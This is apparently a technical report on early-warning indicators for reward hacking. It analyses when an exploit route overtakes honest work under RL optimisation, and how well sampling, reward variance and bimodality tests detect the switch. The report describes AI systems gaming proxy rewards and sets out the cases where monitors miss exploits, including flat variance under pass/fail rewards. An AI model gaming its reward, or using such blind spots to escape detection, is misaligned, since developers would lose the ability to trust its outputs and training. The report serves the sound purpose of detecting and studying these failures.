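# Early-warning indicators for a switch in the dominant route to high reward

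## How the main route to high reward can change as optimisation strengthens

Reinforcement learning scores a system's behaviour and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models apply it after initial training on text. The score may come from a program that checks answers, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts how a person would rate an output. Either way, the score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether code really works. The score is the proxy reward, and the quality developers want it to measure is the true reward.

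Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A policy is the system's rule for producing behaviour; for a language model, it is a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Nearly every proxy therefore has errors that could matter, but whether a given amount of optimisation will reach them remains an open question.

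As optimisation strengthens, the main route to high reward sometimes changes gradually, as when answers grow wordier because longer ones score higher. In other cases, a separate kind of behaviour that was almost absent at the start overtakes honest work as the main source of high scores. Whether anyone can see this switch coming depends on how fast it happens and how much of it is visible beforehand. A simple model of optimisation gives fairly definite predictions for both.

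### The reward-tilted distribution

Fix a prompt. Let p_0(y) be the probability that the starting policy produces the output y, and let r(y) be the proxy reward of that output. Training that maximised average reward and nothing else would, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, end with all the probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie. The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new policy p has moved from p_0: it is the average of log[p(y)/p_0(y)] over outputs drawn from p. The objective becomes

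average of r(y) under p − (1/β) × KL(p‖p_0)

The factor β is the optimisation strength. When β is small the penalty dominates and the policy barely moves; when β is large, reward dominates. (Many papers, that of Korbak and colleagues included, give the letter β to the penalty weight itself, which is the inverse of this quantity.) The policy that maximises the objective is

p_β(y) = p_0(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z(β)

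where Z(β), the sum of p_0(y) exp(βr(y)) over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the reward-tilted distribution: the starting policy, reweighted in favour of high scores. The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) is short. Writing out the KL term shows that the objective, for any candidate p, equals (1/β) log Z(β) − (1/β) KL(p‖p_β). Only the subtracted term depends on p, and it is zero exactly when p = p_β. Any other policy falls short of the optimum by (1/β) KL(p‖p_β).

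Nobody can compute the tilt exactly for a real language model, because Z(β) sums over every possible text, so practical methods approximate it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does this by gradient steps, and Korbak and colleagues show that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the policy and p_β. Best-of-n selection requires no training. It draws n outputs from p_0 and returns the one with the highest score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for long outputs, the two methods are equivalent when n is the exponential of the KL budget. The proof assumes that tokens are drawn independently and that the reward adds up over them.

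At a fixed n, best-of-n matches the tilt less closely. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that plain best-of-n need not resemble the tilt at all. It also analyses a softer variant that picks among the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(βr), and whose divergence from the tilt shrinks like 1/n. In experiments in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), however, plain best-of-n came close to the best attainable trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

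### Routes and the log-odds of an exploit

A route is a distinct kind of behaviour that earns high reward, such as solving the task or exploiting an error in the reward. Suppose every output takes either an honest route H or an exploit route E. Let ε be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that take route E, and let w, the exploit share, be that fraction after tilting. The switch happens when w passes one half.

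Tilting multiplies the weight of each output by exp(βr). The exploit route as a whole therefore gets the weight ε times the average of exp(βr) over the starting policy's exploit outputs, and the honest route gets (1−ε) times the average over its honest outputs. Write A_E(β) and A_H(β) for the logarithms of these two averages. Z(β) cancels in the ratio, which leaves

log[w/(1−w)] = log[ε/(1−ε)] + A_E(β) − A_H(β)

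The left side is the log-odds of the exploit, and the switch happens where it crosses zero. On the right, log[ε/(1−ε)] is the starting log-odds, which is negative for a rare exploit, and A_E − A_H is the amount optimisation adds. At any β, the log-odds rise at a rate equal to the difference between the two routes' average rewards at that β.

For two individual outputs, the formula reduces to their starting odds times exp(β × their reward difference). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this form to explain reward hacking. If the proxy ranks a bad image above a good one, the optimum shifts the odds towards the bad one by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in proxy reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two outputs with equal reward keep their starting odds at every β.

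So a switch needs a difference in reward between the two routes. If a checker only passes or fails answers, and a wrong answer that passes earns the same 1 as a right one, the optimum raises the probability of both by the same factor, so an exploit that starts as a minority of accepted answers remains one. This reasoning is specific to a KL penalty. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, compare penalties on a distribution with two humps. The KL solution changes the humps' relative weights, whereas the solution under a Wasserstein penalty, which grows with the distance that probability is moved, shifts the probability itself towards higher reward.

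Real training can depart from the formula. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested the equal-reward case on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a transformer small enough to list the probability of every answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8 per cent of what it accepted, a share the tilted distribution would have left unchanged. Training cut it to 2.5 per cent when each wrong string was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong string was accepted on all 64, the share ended at 16 per cent, a rise within the error bar, but at a higher learning rate it rose by about 60 percentage points. These changes occur because all problems share one set of parameters, so training on a problem where a wrong answer is accepted raises that answer's probability on the others, while training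 on a problem where it is rejected lowers it.

Gradient training also departs from the tilted distribution in a second way, which affects warning time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives how the same log-odds move under gradient training on a pass/fail reward. One term in its equation grows with the exploit's current share of accepted outputs, so exploitation reinforces itself, other things equal, whereas in the tilted distribution the rate depends only on the reward gap. Optimisation strength is therefore best read as an idealised timescale. It gives the order of events and the quantities that matter, but real training may move faster or slower.

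### A running example

Suppose that at the start honest outputs have proxy rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that exploit outputs follow one with mean 5 and the same spread, and that one output in a million takes the exploit route, so ε = 10⁻⁶. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, the log-average of exp(βr) is mβ + β²/2. Hence A_H = β²/2 and A_E = 5β + β²/2, the squared terms cancel, and the log-odds are

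log[w/(1−w)] ≈ −13.8 + 5β

They start at −13.8, rise by 5 for each unit of β and reach zero at β ≈ 2.76.

| Optimisation strength β | Exploit share w | Exploits expected in 1,000 outputs | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| 1.60 | 0.30% | 3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 22 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 21% | 212 | 3.6 |
| 2.76 | 50% | 500 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 77% | 766 | 6.8 |
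| 3.5 | 98% | 976 | 8.4 |

The average honest output scores β, so honest work keeps improving as optimisation strengthens. Up to β = 2, the average reward follows that line almost exactly, and the run would look healthy to somebody watching only the average. By β = 2.75, half the outputs are exploits. The log-odds of an exploit rise in a straight line from the start, and the increase looks sudden entirely because log-odds are converted to percentages.

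The straight line depends on the equal spreads. If the exploit's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, the log-odds would curve upwards and the switch would come at β ≈ 2.17. If every exploit scored exactly 5, the log-odds would curve downwards. The exploit's share would peak at 21 per cent, at β = 5, and then decline, because the best honest outputs would by then score more than 5. The switch is avoided in this case only because honest scores have no ceiling. Many real tasks do have a ceiling, such as passing all the tests, and where an exploit can score above it, enough optimisation always brings the switch.

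Best-of-n behaves differently with the same numbers. It can only return an answer it has drawn. As Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, its chance of finding a rare exploit therefore depends on how rare the exploit is and on the number of draws. In the running example, exploits win half the time only at around 1.3 million draws per answer. At a thousand draws, only about one pool in a thousand contains an exploit, however much higher the exploit would score. The softer variant has the same limitation, and its 1/n guarantee does not remove it at practical pool sizes.

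### When the change becomes a jump

In the example, the exploit share climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over 0.88 units of β, which is quick but hardly a jump. The climb becomes a jump when outputs are long and both the reward gap and log(1/ε) grow in proportion to length. If L is the length, gL is the reward gap, ε = exp(−cL) is the starting share, and the two routes' spreads cancel as before, then the log-odds are roughly L(gβ − c). The switch stays at β = c/g whatever the length, but the window between 10 and 90 per cent is 4.4/(gL) wide, so it narrows as outputs lengthen. If outputs in the example are ten times longer, with a gap of 50 and a starting share of 10⁻⁶⁰, the switch is still at β = 2.76 but the window shrinks to 0.09.

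In the limit of very long outputs, the route with the larger weight determines the scaled log-normaliser, log Z(β)/L. Its slope is the average reward per unit of length. Where the two routes' curves cross, the slope changes abruptly and the average reward jumps from the honest value to the exploit value. Physicists call this kind of jump between competing states a first-order transition. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) gives the general result in terms of the rate function, which measures how fast the probability of each average reward decays with length. If the rate function has two separate valleys, and so is not convex, the scaled log-normaliser must have a kink.

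Long outputs alone do not make the switch between routes sudden. Yang and colleagues assume that the model draws tokens independently and that the reward adds up over them. The tilted distribution then factorises into one tilted choice per token, so each token's distribution shifts gradually as β rises. A sudden switch requires something that commits the whole output to one route or the other.

The argument for a sharp switch applies only to exploits that scale in the required way. Where reward accumulates step by step, and an exploit needs a long run of moves that the starting policy would each find unlikely, both required proportionalities look reasonable. If the reward is a single pass or fail at the end, the reward gap stays fixed however long the output gets. If an exploit depends on one early decision, its starting share does not shrink with length. If its reward gap does grow with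 length, the switch moves to ever smaller β, and on a long task it can happen almost as soon as optimisation begins. Sharpness therefore depends on the particular exploit and reward, and should not be assumed for all exploits.

### How early a sample can reveal the exploit

The most direct way to look for an exploit is to sample outputs from the current policy and read them. If a fraction w of the policy's outputs use the exploit, the chance that none of n sampled outputs does is (1−w)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when w ≈ 3/n, since ln 20 ≈ 3. A sample of n outputs therefore has a 95 per cent chance of revealing the exploit once the exploit's log-odds reach about −ln(n/3).

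From there the log-odds have to climb ln(n/3) to get to zero. In the running example they climb at 5 per unit of β, so the lead time, the distance between first sight and the switch, is

lead ≈ ln(n/3)/5

With n = 1,000 the exploit comes into view at β ≈ 1.60, a lead of 1.16. The starting share ε has dropped out. An exploit a thousand times rarer, with ε = 10⁻⁹, switches at β ≈ 4.14 and becomes visible at 2.98, again 1.16 in advance. Rarity postpones the whole sequence without stretching its last act. (An exploit common enough to show up in the first sample is the exception, since its lead cannot exceed the whole distance from β = 0.)

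Reading more outputs increases the lead only slightly. Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.46, so the lead grows from 0.70 with 100 outputs to 1.62 with 10,000. Repeated checks help somewhat, because each gives another chance to find an exploit. Reading 1,000 fresh outputs at every 0.1 of β, and raising the alarm at the first exploit found, increases the lead from 1.16 to about 1.35. The reward gap matters far more, since the lead is inversely proportional to it. Exploits with the largest rewards therefore leave the least time. In the version of the example with outputs ten times longer, reading 1,000 outputs gives a lead of only 0.12.

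These figures are optimistic because they assume that whoever reads the sample will recognise an exploit on sight. Some exploits succeed because their outputs look right.

### The switch and the peak of true reward

True reward can start to fall before the switch. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study best-of-n and related selection methods. They define a hacking threshold as the strength of selection beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. This threshold is where true reward peaks, whereas the switch is a change in how most outputs reach high reward, so the two need not coincide.

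Suppose, in the running example, that an honest output's true reward equals its score and an exploit's true reward is zero. The average true reward is then (1−w)β. It peaks at 2.09 when β ≈ 2.29, where only about 9 per cent of outputs are exploits, and falls to 1.38 by the switch. If each exploit does harm, with a true value of −5, the peak moves down to β ≈ 2.06, where about 3 per cent of outputs are exploits. If each exploit is partly useful, with a true value of 2.5, the peak comes slightly after the switch, at β ≈ 2.84. True reward need not have such a peak, since Khalaf and colleagues also allow for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a recovery.

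If exploits are worthless, the warning that a sample of 1,000 outputs gives before the best stopping point falls from 1.16 to 0.69. The switch is still more convenient to study than the best stopping point, because the exploit share defines it without quantifying true reward.

### An early case of abrupt change

The worry about missing warnings goes back to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They trained agents on nine deliberately faulty proxies in four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They measured optimisation power mainly by the size of the agent's network, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude. True reward fell on five of the nine proxies. On four of those five, behaviour also changed suddenly at some network size as true reward fell, which they called a phase transition.

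In the clearest example, an agent controlled cars that had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Networks above a certain size parked the cars on the ramp. Highway traffic, which greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the stranded cars increased the average commute time. Pan and colleagues wrote that there is "little prior warning" of such transitions and concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case.

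Their evidence supports that conclusion well, but it is weaker support for anything stronger. Each point on their curves is a separately trained network, so they found only that average proxy and true reward showed no warning trend across network sizes. In the running example too, the average shows almost no sign of the switch until shortly before it happens, even though the log-odds rise the whole time. They did not report whether the networks just below the critical size occasionally parked a car.

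They tried to build detectors that compared a suspect policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had already judged acceptable. A detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best score was 88.9 per cent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, and each task had only 10 to 23 policies to judge. Detection here was also easier than early warning, because the problematic policies had already gone wrong.

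### What makes a warning useful

An indicator needs enough lead time for someone to act between its warning and onset, the step at which exploitation first passes a stated threshold. Studies set that threshold at different levels, so their lead times can be compared only after correcting for the difference. In the running example, onset at a 10 per cent threshold comes 0.44 units of β before the switch. That gap is more than a third of the lead time that 1,000 outputs provide.

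A more sensitive alarm gives earlier warnings but more false ones. Ecologists have measured this trade-off while looking for early signs of collapse in living populations. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, an alarm threshold of one standard deviation gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but more than half of them were false. A threshold of two standard deviations cut false alarms to about 10 per cent but caught at most 65 per cent of the real cases. A better threshold does not remove every false alarm. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show the standard warning signals but never undergo a transition. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If a training run has 100 checkpoints, and each independently carries a 1 per cent risk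 of a false alarm, the run has a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

An indicator must also add information beyond the current exploit share. A statistic that moves only once 5 per cent of outputs are exploits may be a sound measurement, but reading a few dozen outputs would reveal the same thing.

Moya and colleagues prove that, for a pass/fail checker that accepts every correct answer, the complete training record (outputs, rewards, probabilities and gradients) has the same distribution whether some accepted answers are wrong or none are. No monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart. This is a worst-case result, since it covers every possible assignment of right and wrong to the accepted answers. It does not apply to a person who knows what a correct proof looks like, because that person brings in a judgement of correctness from outside the record. At a budget of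 1,000 outputs in the running example, a new indicator is therefore worth adding if it gives a warning before β ≈ 1.60, or if it identifies exploits that a reader of those outputs would have accepted as honest work.

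## Rising variance of reward

Training already scores every output, so the variance of those scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is easy to monitor without reading the outputs. Rising variance can signal a switch because the scores form one cluster while nearly all outputs take the honest route, then spread out when exploits appear and score much higher.

### Variance as the slope of mean reward

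For the reward-tilted distribution, the link between variance and the switch is exact. Write A(β) for log Z(β), the log-normaliser. Differentiating it once gives

A′(β) = Σ p_0(y) r(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z(β) = average of r under p_β

This is the usual gradient formula for exponential families, the distributions that such reweighting produces, which Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, connects to KL-penalised training. Differentiating again gives

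A″(β) = average of r² − (average of r)² = variance of r under p_β

The variance of reward at a given β is therefore the rate at which mean reward rises with β at that point. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives the corresponding result for a large step in β. The total gain in mean reward from the starting policy to p_β equals the covariance between r and the weight exp(βr)/Z(β), taken over the starting policy's outputs. For very small β, this covariance is approximately β times the variance of reward under the starting policy.

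So a perfectly measured curve of mean reward would contain all the information in the variance. Variance is still useful in practice because one checkpoint is enough to estimate it, whereas estimating the curve's slope requires two checkpoints and the change in β between them, which real training rarely provides.

With two routes, the variance splits into three parts:

variance = (1−w)V_H + wV_E + w(1−w)G²

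V_H and V_E are the variances of reward within the honest and exploit routes, and G is the gap between their mean rewards, all measured at the current β. Only the last term comes from mixing the two routes. It is near zero when either route dominates and largest when the two are equally likely.

In the running example, each route has a reward variance of 1 and the gap between their mean rewards is 5 at every β, so the overall variance of reward is 1 + 25w(1−w).

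| Optimisation strength β | Exploit share w | Variance of reward | Distance to the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.30% | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| 2.00 | 2.2% | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| 2.14 | 4.2% | 2.00 | 0.63 |
| 2.29 | 8.8% | 3.00 | 0.47 |
| 2.57 | 28% | 6.00 | 0.19 |
| 2.76 | 50% | 7.25 | 0 |
| 3.50 | 98% | 1.60 | already passed |

Variance moves before the mean. At an exploit share of 1 per cent, exploits have raised average reward by less than 3 per cent but variance by a quarter. However, an alarm set at double the starting variance goes off only at a share of 4.2 per cent, by which point reading about 70 outputs would very probably turn up an exploit. An alarm set at triple goes off when about 33 outputs would be enough. If exploits are worthless, true reward peaks at β ≈ 2.29, just as the tripling alarm goes off, so that alarm comes too late to protect it.

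By the last row of the table (β = 3.5), nearly every output is an exploit and the variance has almost returned to normal. Anyone who starts monitoring or takes a new baseline at that point will see a run that looks stable.

### How much the threshold matters

In theory, a tighter threshold does far better. With 10,000 scored outputs per check, the standard error of a variance of 1 is about 0.014. An alarm set three standard errors above the baseline, at 1.04, corresponds to an exploit share of 0.17 per cent, at β ≈ 1.49. That gives a lead of 1.28, slightly better than reading 1,000 outputs, without anyone having to read them.

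This warning sign depends on the honest route's own variance staying constant to within a few per cent for the whole run. It does so here because tilting a normal distribution shifts it without widening it. In general, variance under the tilt changes with β at a rate equal to the third central moment of reward, which measures how lopsided the scores are. If honest scores have a long upper tail, variance rises even without an exploit. For example, honest scores that follow an exponential distribution with variance 1 have three times that variance by β ≈ 0.42. A ceiling has the opposite effect, since honest scores bunch up beneath it and their variance falls, which can hide an exploit's contribution.

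Loose thresholds avoid some of these false alarms, but they miss switches between routes with similar rewards and give limited warning of others. If both routes have a spread of 1 and the gap between them is G, the variance peaks at 1 + G²/4, so it never triples when the gap is below about 2.8. With a wider gap, the variance triples at a smaller exploit share, but the log-odds also climb faster. These effects nearly balance, and the lead from a tripling rule never exceeds about 0.47 units of β. The running example, with a gap of 5, is close to this maximum.

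Even with longer outputs, the rule gives a later warning than sampling does. If the example's outputs are ten times longer and the gap is 50, the honest variance would be 10, assuming scores add up independently along the output. Variance then triples 0.10 before the switch, whereas first sight in a sample of 1,000 comes 0.12 before it.

### Exploits that leave variance flat

Pass/fail rewards are even harder. If a fraction q of outputs pass, the variance is q(1−q), which is at most 0.25. If honest outputs pass 30 per cent of the time and exploits always pass, gradient training could still make the exploit dominant, but the tilt alone would not.

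If the honest pass rate stays at 30 per cent while the exploit spreads, then q = 0.3 + 0.7w. The variance starts at 0.21, peaks at 0.25 when 29 per cent of outputs are exploits, falls to 0.23 at the switch, and reaches zero when all outputs are exploits. An alarm set at double or triple the baseline therefore never goes off. The mixing term does grow, but exploits that always pass have no variance of their own, and they replace honest outputs whose rewards vary.

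A better threshold would not help, because the variance of a 0/1 reward depends only on the pass rate. A model that legitimately raises its pass rate from 30 to 65 per cent produces the same variance curve as one that reaches 65 per cent by exploiting the checker on half its outputs. In Moya and colleagues' setting, variance adds no information to the ordinary reward curve, which depends only on total acceptance.

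Graded rewards can also hide an exploit. In the earlier variant where every exploit scores exactly 5, the gap between exploit and honest scores closes as honest scores improve, and the variance never rises more than about 10 per cent above its starting value, even though exploits reach a fifth of outputs.

After a model switches to an exploit that works the same way on every prompt, reward variance falls below its starting level. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small language model whose reward depended on the length of its completions. The model came to fill its 256-token limit with random numbers on every prompt. All completions then had the same length, so the logged reward and its standard deviation both went flat within the first 1% of the dataset.

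Practical advice therefore differs on whether a rise or a fall in variance is the warning. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about reinforcement learning on small budgets, Verma (2026) warns about the standard deviation of reward falling towards zero, because the model learns nothing from a group of outputs that all score the same. The book's entry on reward hacking through repetitive text lists different signs: reward flat or rising, KL divergence rising and an independent judge's score falling. Verma says that most failed runs show warnings 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks, but that figure covers every kind of failure and several instruments, so it does not show how early a change in variance would appear.

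### Three different variances

The identity above applies to the variance of scores across outputs to a single fixed prompt. A training log may use the same name for a different quantity.

One alternative is the variance of all scores in a batch, pooled over prompts. This equals the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' mean scores, so it mixes the model's behaviour with differences in difficulty. Pooling also dilutes an exploit that works on only some prompts. Suppose the exploit in the running example is possible on one prompt in ten and honest scores are alike on all prompts. Pooled variance triples when 8.8 per cent of *all* outputs are exploits, or 88 per cent of outputs on the vulnerable prompts. That happens at β ≈ 3.16, well after the switch on those prompts at 2.76. Variance computed separately for each vulnerable prompt would have tripled at 2.29, before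 the switch.

Engineers at Microsoft (2026) describe a similar problem in long training runs with tool-using models, where loss, average reward and average KL can all remain stable while rare but catastrophic behaviour increases. They compute their diagnostics separately for each type of interaction, for instance before and after a tool call. Dividing the data this way adds noise, because a variance estimate from 16 outputs to one prompt is very rough, and any of the thousands of separate estimates can raise a false alarm.

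A log may also track how much the batch average fluctuates from step to step. This fluctuation is what matters for critical slowing down, and it can behave differently from the spread of individual scores. Averaging 1,000 independent outputs divides their variance by 1,000, so in the running example sampling noise would contribute a variance of 0.001 at the start and about 0.007 at the switch. Changes in the prompts or the learning rate could easily contribute much more.

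### What else moves the variance

Task difficulty directly affects variance under pass/fail rewards. Prompts that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails contribute little variance, and prompts that it passes about half the time contribute most. If a curriculum moves from problems with a 95 per cent pass rate to problems with a 70 per cent pass rate, variance within prompts rises more than fourfold, from 0.0475 to 0.21, even if the model has found no exploit. Filtering out prompts on which all attempts get the same score, which Verma recommends to preserve the gradient, also raises the measured variance.

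Sparse rewards produce the same false alarm when a model is learning the task as intended. A model that passes 5 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.0475, and that figure has roughly tripled by the time it passes 17 per cent of the time, which is the progress developers hope for. Learning also requires some variance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves an upper bound on the size of the training gradient that shrinks with the variance of reward for a prompt, so a policy whose outputs all score alike barely changes. A rise in variance may just mean that good outputs have started to score higher than bad ones.

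Normalising rewards can erase a rise in their variance. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of outputs for each prompt. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, as *The post-training instrument cluster* sets out. In any group whose scores differ, the normalised scores have a variance of 1 by construction, so a monitor has to use the raw scores.

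Dividing by the standard deviation also affects when the switch happens. In a group of 16, no output can be more than √15 (about 3.9) standard deviations above the mean, however large its raw reward. A rare exploit with an enormous reward is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one with a large reward, whereas under the tilt the bigger gap would bring the switch sooner. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also biases the policy gradient estimate, which is another reason to treat any conversion from β to GRPO training steps as approximate.

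### A variance alarm in practice

The open-source training monitor rlwatch uses variance in roughly the form described here. Its *Reward hacking proxy* skips a warm-up period, 50 steps by default, then computes a baseline variance from the next 20 steps and freezes it. It issues a warning when the current variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert at six times. These thresholds correspond to standard deviations about 1.7 and 2.4 times the baseline. If the user supplies individual scores, a separate check tests up to 200 of them for two peaks.

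In the running example, the warning would come 0.47 before the switch and the critical alert 0.19 before it. Because the baseline is frozen, any later change in the prompts or in honest performance counts towards the threshold. The documentation acknowledges part of this problem and suggests a higher multiplier for sparse 0/1 rewards. That would reduce false alarms when the starting pass rate is very low. It would not help when the pass rate starts at 30 per cent, because variance can then rise by at most 19 per cent, so no single multiplier suits both cases.

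rlwatch has a separate detector for slow exploitation, *Reward mean drift*, because gradual gaming need not make variance spike. It looks for average reward moving in one direction over many consecutive steps, but genuine improvement produces the same pattern. The documentation for the variance rule gives no measured lead times or error rates, so rlwatch is evidence that practitioners take the idea seriously, but not that the thresholds work.

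### Evidence from training runs

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested reward variance as a standalone indicator by logging it before a known onset and reporting its lead time and false alarms, though several come close.

In *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, a research report on a personal blog, Chauhan (2025) claims to give warnings 700 to 2,800 steps before the onset of hacking, with no false alarms. The alarm tracks the autocorrelation of the hacking rate (how strongly its fluctuations persist over time) rather than the variance of reward. It therefore needs labels for which outputs are exploits, and anyone with those labels could count the exploits directly. When only final answers earned reward, the alarm detected a third of the onsets.

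The report gives a reward variance of 0.177 when the model is rewarded for final answers and 0.0018 when it is rewarded for individual reasoning steps. Chauhan argues that the noisier signal drives the model towards shortcuts. But the figures cover only 50 steps with one random seed, while the earliest onset in the report comes at step 1,100. A pass/fail reward with a 23 per cent pass rate would also have a variance of 0.177, whether or not the checker had a flaw.

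Other detectors combine many signals or leave variance out. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests (2025)* feeds ten features into an anomaly detector, including reward variance, mean, skewness and autocorrelation, so an alarm cannot be attributed to variance alone. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, trained a model to predict whether an output's learned reward would rise while a judge's score fell between one checkpoint and the next. The inputs included earlier scores, KL divergence, length and repetition, but not the variance of reward across outputs. The model caught 79 per cent of these cases, but five out of six of its alarms were false. These figures may overstate its performance, because the training and test data shared prompts and training runs.

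*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) runs a sounder test on agents that collapse when training rewards them for accurate predictions. Its alarm for collapse combines falling entropy (less varied outputs), very high prediction scores and outputs close to the length limit. The thresholds were set on four collapsed runs and then frozen. On three further collapsed runs, the alarm went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before collapse, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Three collapses are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the design is sound, and a variance alarm could be tested the same way.

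Rising variance could be tested as an early warning on existing data. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded the reward and a hacking label for each sampled output at every step of 325 coding runs across 33 training recipes, and they plan to release the records. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs are exploits, which matches the definition of the switch used here. Onset varied even between repeated runs of the same recipe, where the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 24 per cent on average. Lead times would therefore have to be measured separately for each run, with thresholds chosen on one set of recipes and tested on another. The recipes also differ in prompt order, so the data would show how often a change of curriculum sets off the alarm.

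In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately flawed an AI judge so that it gave a 0.5 bonus to outputs with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Exploitation took hold in six runs, with onsets between steps 68 and 478. They compared several detectors that search training logs for the onset, none of which used a variance rule. If the feature leaves the rest of the score unchanged, the two routes differ in average reward by 0.5, and a mix of them adds at most 0.0625 to the variance. Variance would triple only if the rest of the score had a standard deviation below about 0.18, so in these runs a threshold of three times baseline could easily miss an exploit already present in half the outputs.

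## Two-peaked distributions of reward or behaviour

Variance is a single number, so an exploit and a wider spread of honest scores can raise it by the same amount. A histogram holds more information. If exploits score well above honest outputs, they should form a second peak, making the distribution bimodal (its density has two local maxima). A wider spread of honest scores would not add a peak.

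"Two-peaked" can describe three different observations. The distribution of rewards can have two peaks, outputs can form two clusters by behaviour regardless of their reward, or a system can alternate between two states over time, which ecologists call flickering. An exploit can produce any one of these without the others, so evidence about flickering in lakes, for example, does not apply to reward histograms.

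### How large the second group has to be

Mixing two groups does not always give two peaks. For two normal distributions of equal width, the exact condition has been known for a long time, and Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, derive it from a more general result that holds in any number of dimensions. Let G be the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations. If G is 2 or less, the mixture has one peak whatever the proportions. If G is larger, a second peak appears once the odds of the smaller group exceed

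w/(1−w) = [(1+s)/(1−s)] × exp(−G²s/2), where s = √(1 − 4/G²)

In the running example, G is 5 and the condition is met at an exploit share of 0.024 per cent. The share reaches that level at β ≈ 1.10, which is 1.66 before the switch. But a sample of 200 outputs at that point would contain 0.05 exploits on average, so about 19 in 20 such samples would contain none.

| Gap G | Smallest exploit share that gives two peaks | Distance to the switch (in β) | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of including one exploit |
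|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 38% | 0.20 | 7 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.48 | 14 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 1.07 | 220 |
| 5 | 0.024% | 1.66 | 12,300 |

The required share falls very steeply as the gap widens. (For a gap of 3, *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023) also puts the change at about 20 per cent.) The date when the true distribution becomes bimodal is a poor guide to when anyone would find out. If the gap is narrow, someone reading a couple of dozen outputs would probably see an exploit before the second peak existed. If the gap is wide, the second peak exists long before a sample of practical size could show it.

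### Testing a sample for a second peak

A histogram of a few hundred scores is bumpy even when the underlying distribution has one peak, so a monitor needs a statistical test. A common choice is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985. It uses the sample's cumulative curve, which gives the fraction of outputs at or below each score. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the sample's curve and the closest curve of that shape.

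The test then compares the dip with the dips of equally large samples from a uniform distribution. *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* explains that the uniform is used because large samples from it are thought to have larger dips than samples from any other one-peaked distribution. This makes the test cautious. In simulations in *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025), it wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of normal samples with 20 to 50 values as having more than one peak, and practically none of the larger ones.

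This caution makes the test less sensitive to a small second group. For samples of 100, Maechler's *p-values for the dip test* gives a cut-off of 0.0471, which one uniform sample in ten exceeds. The cut-off shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, a scaling used in Maechler's note *diptest issues*, so it is about 0.015 for 1,000 outputs.

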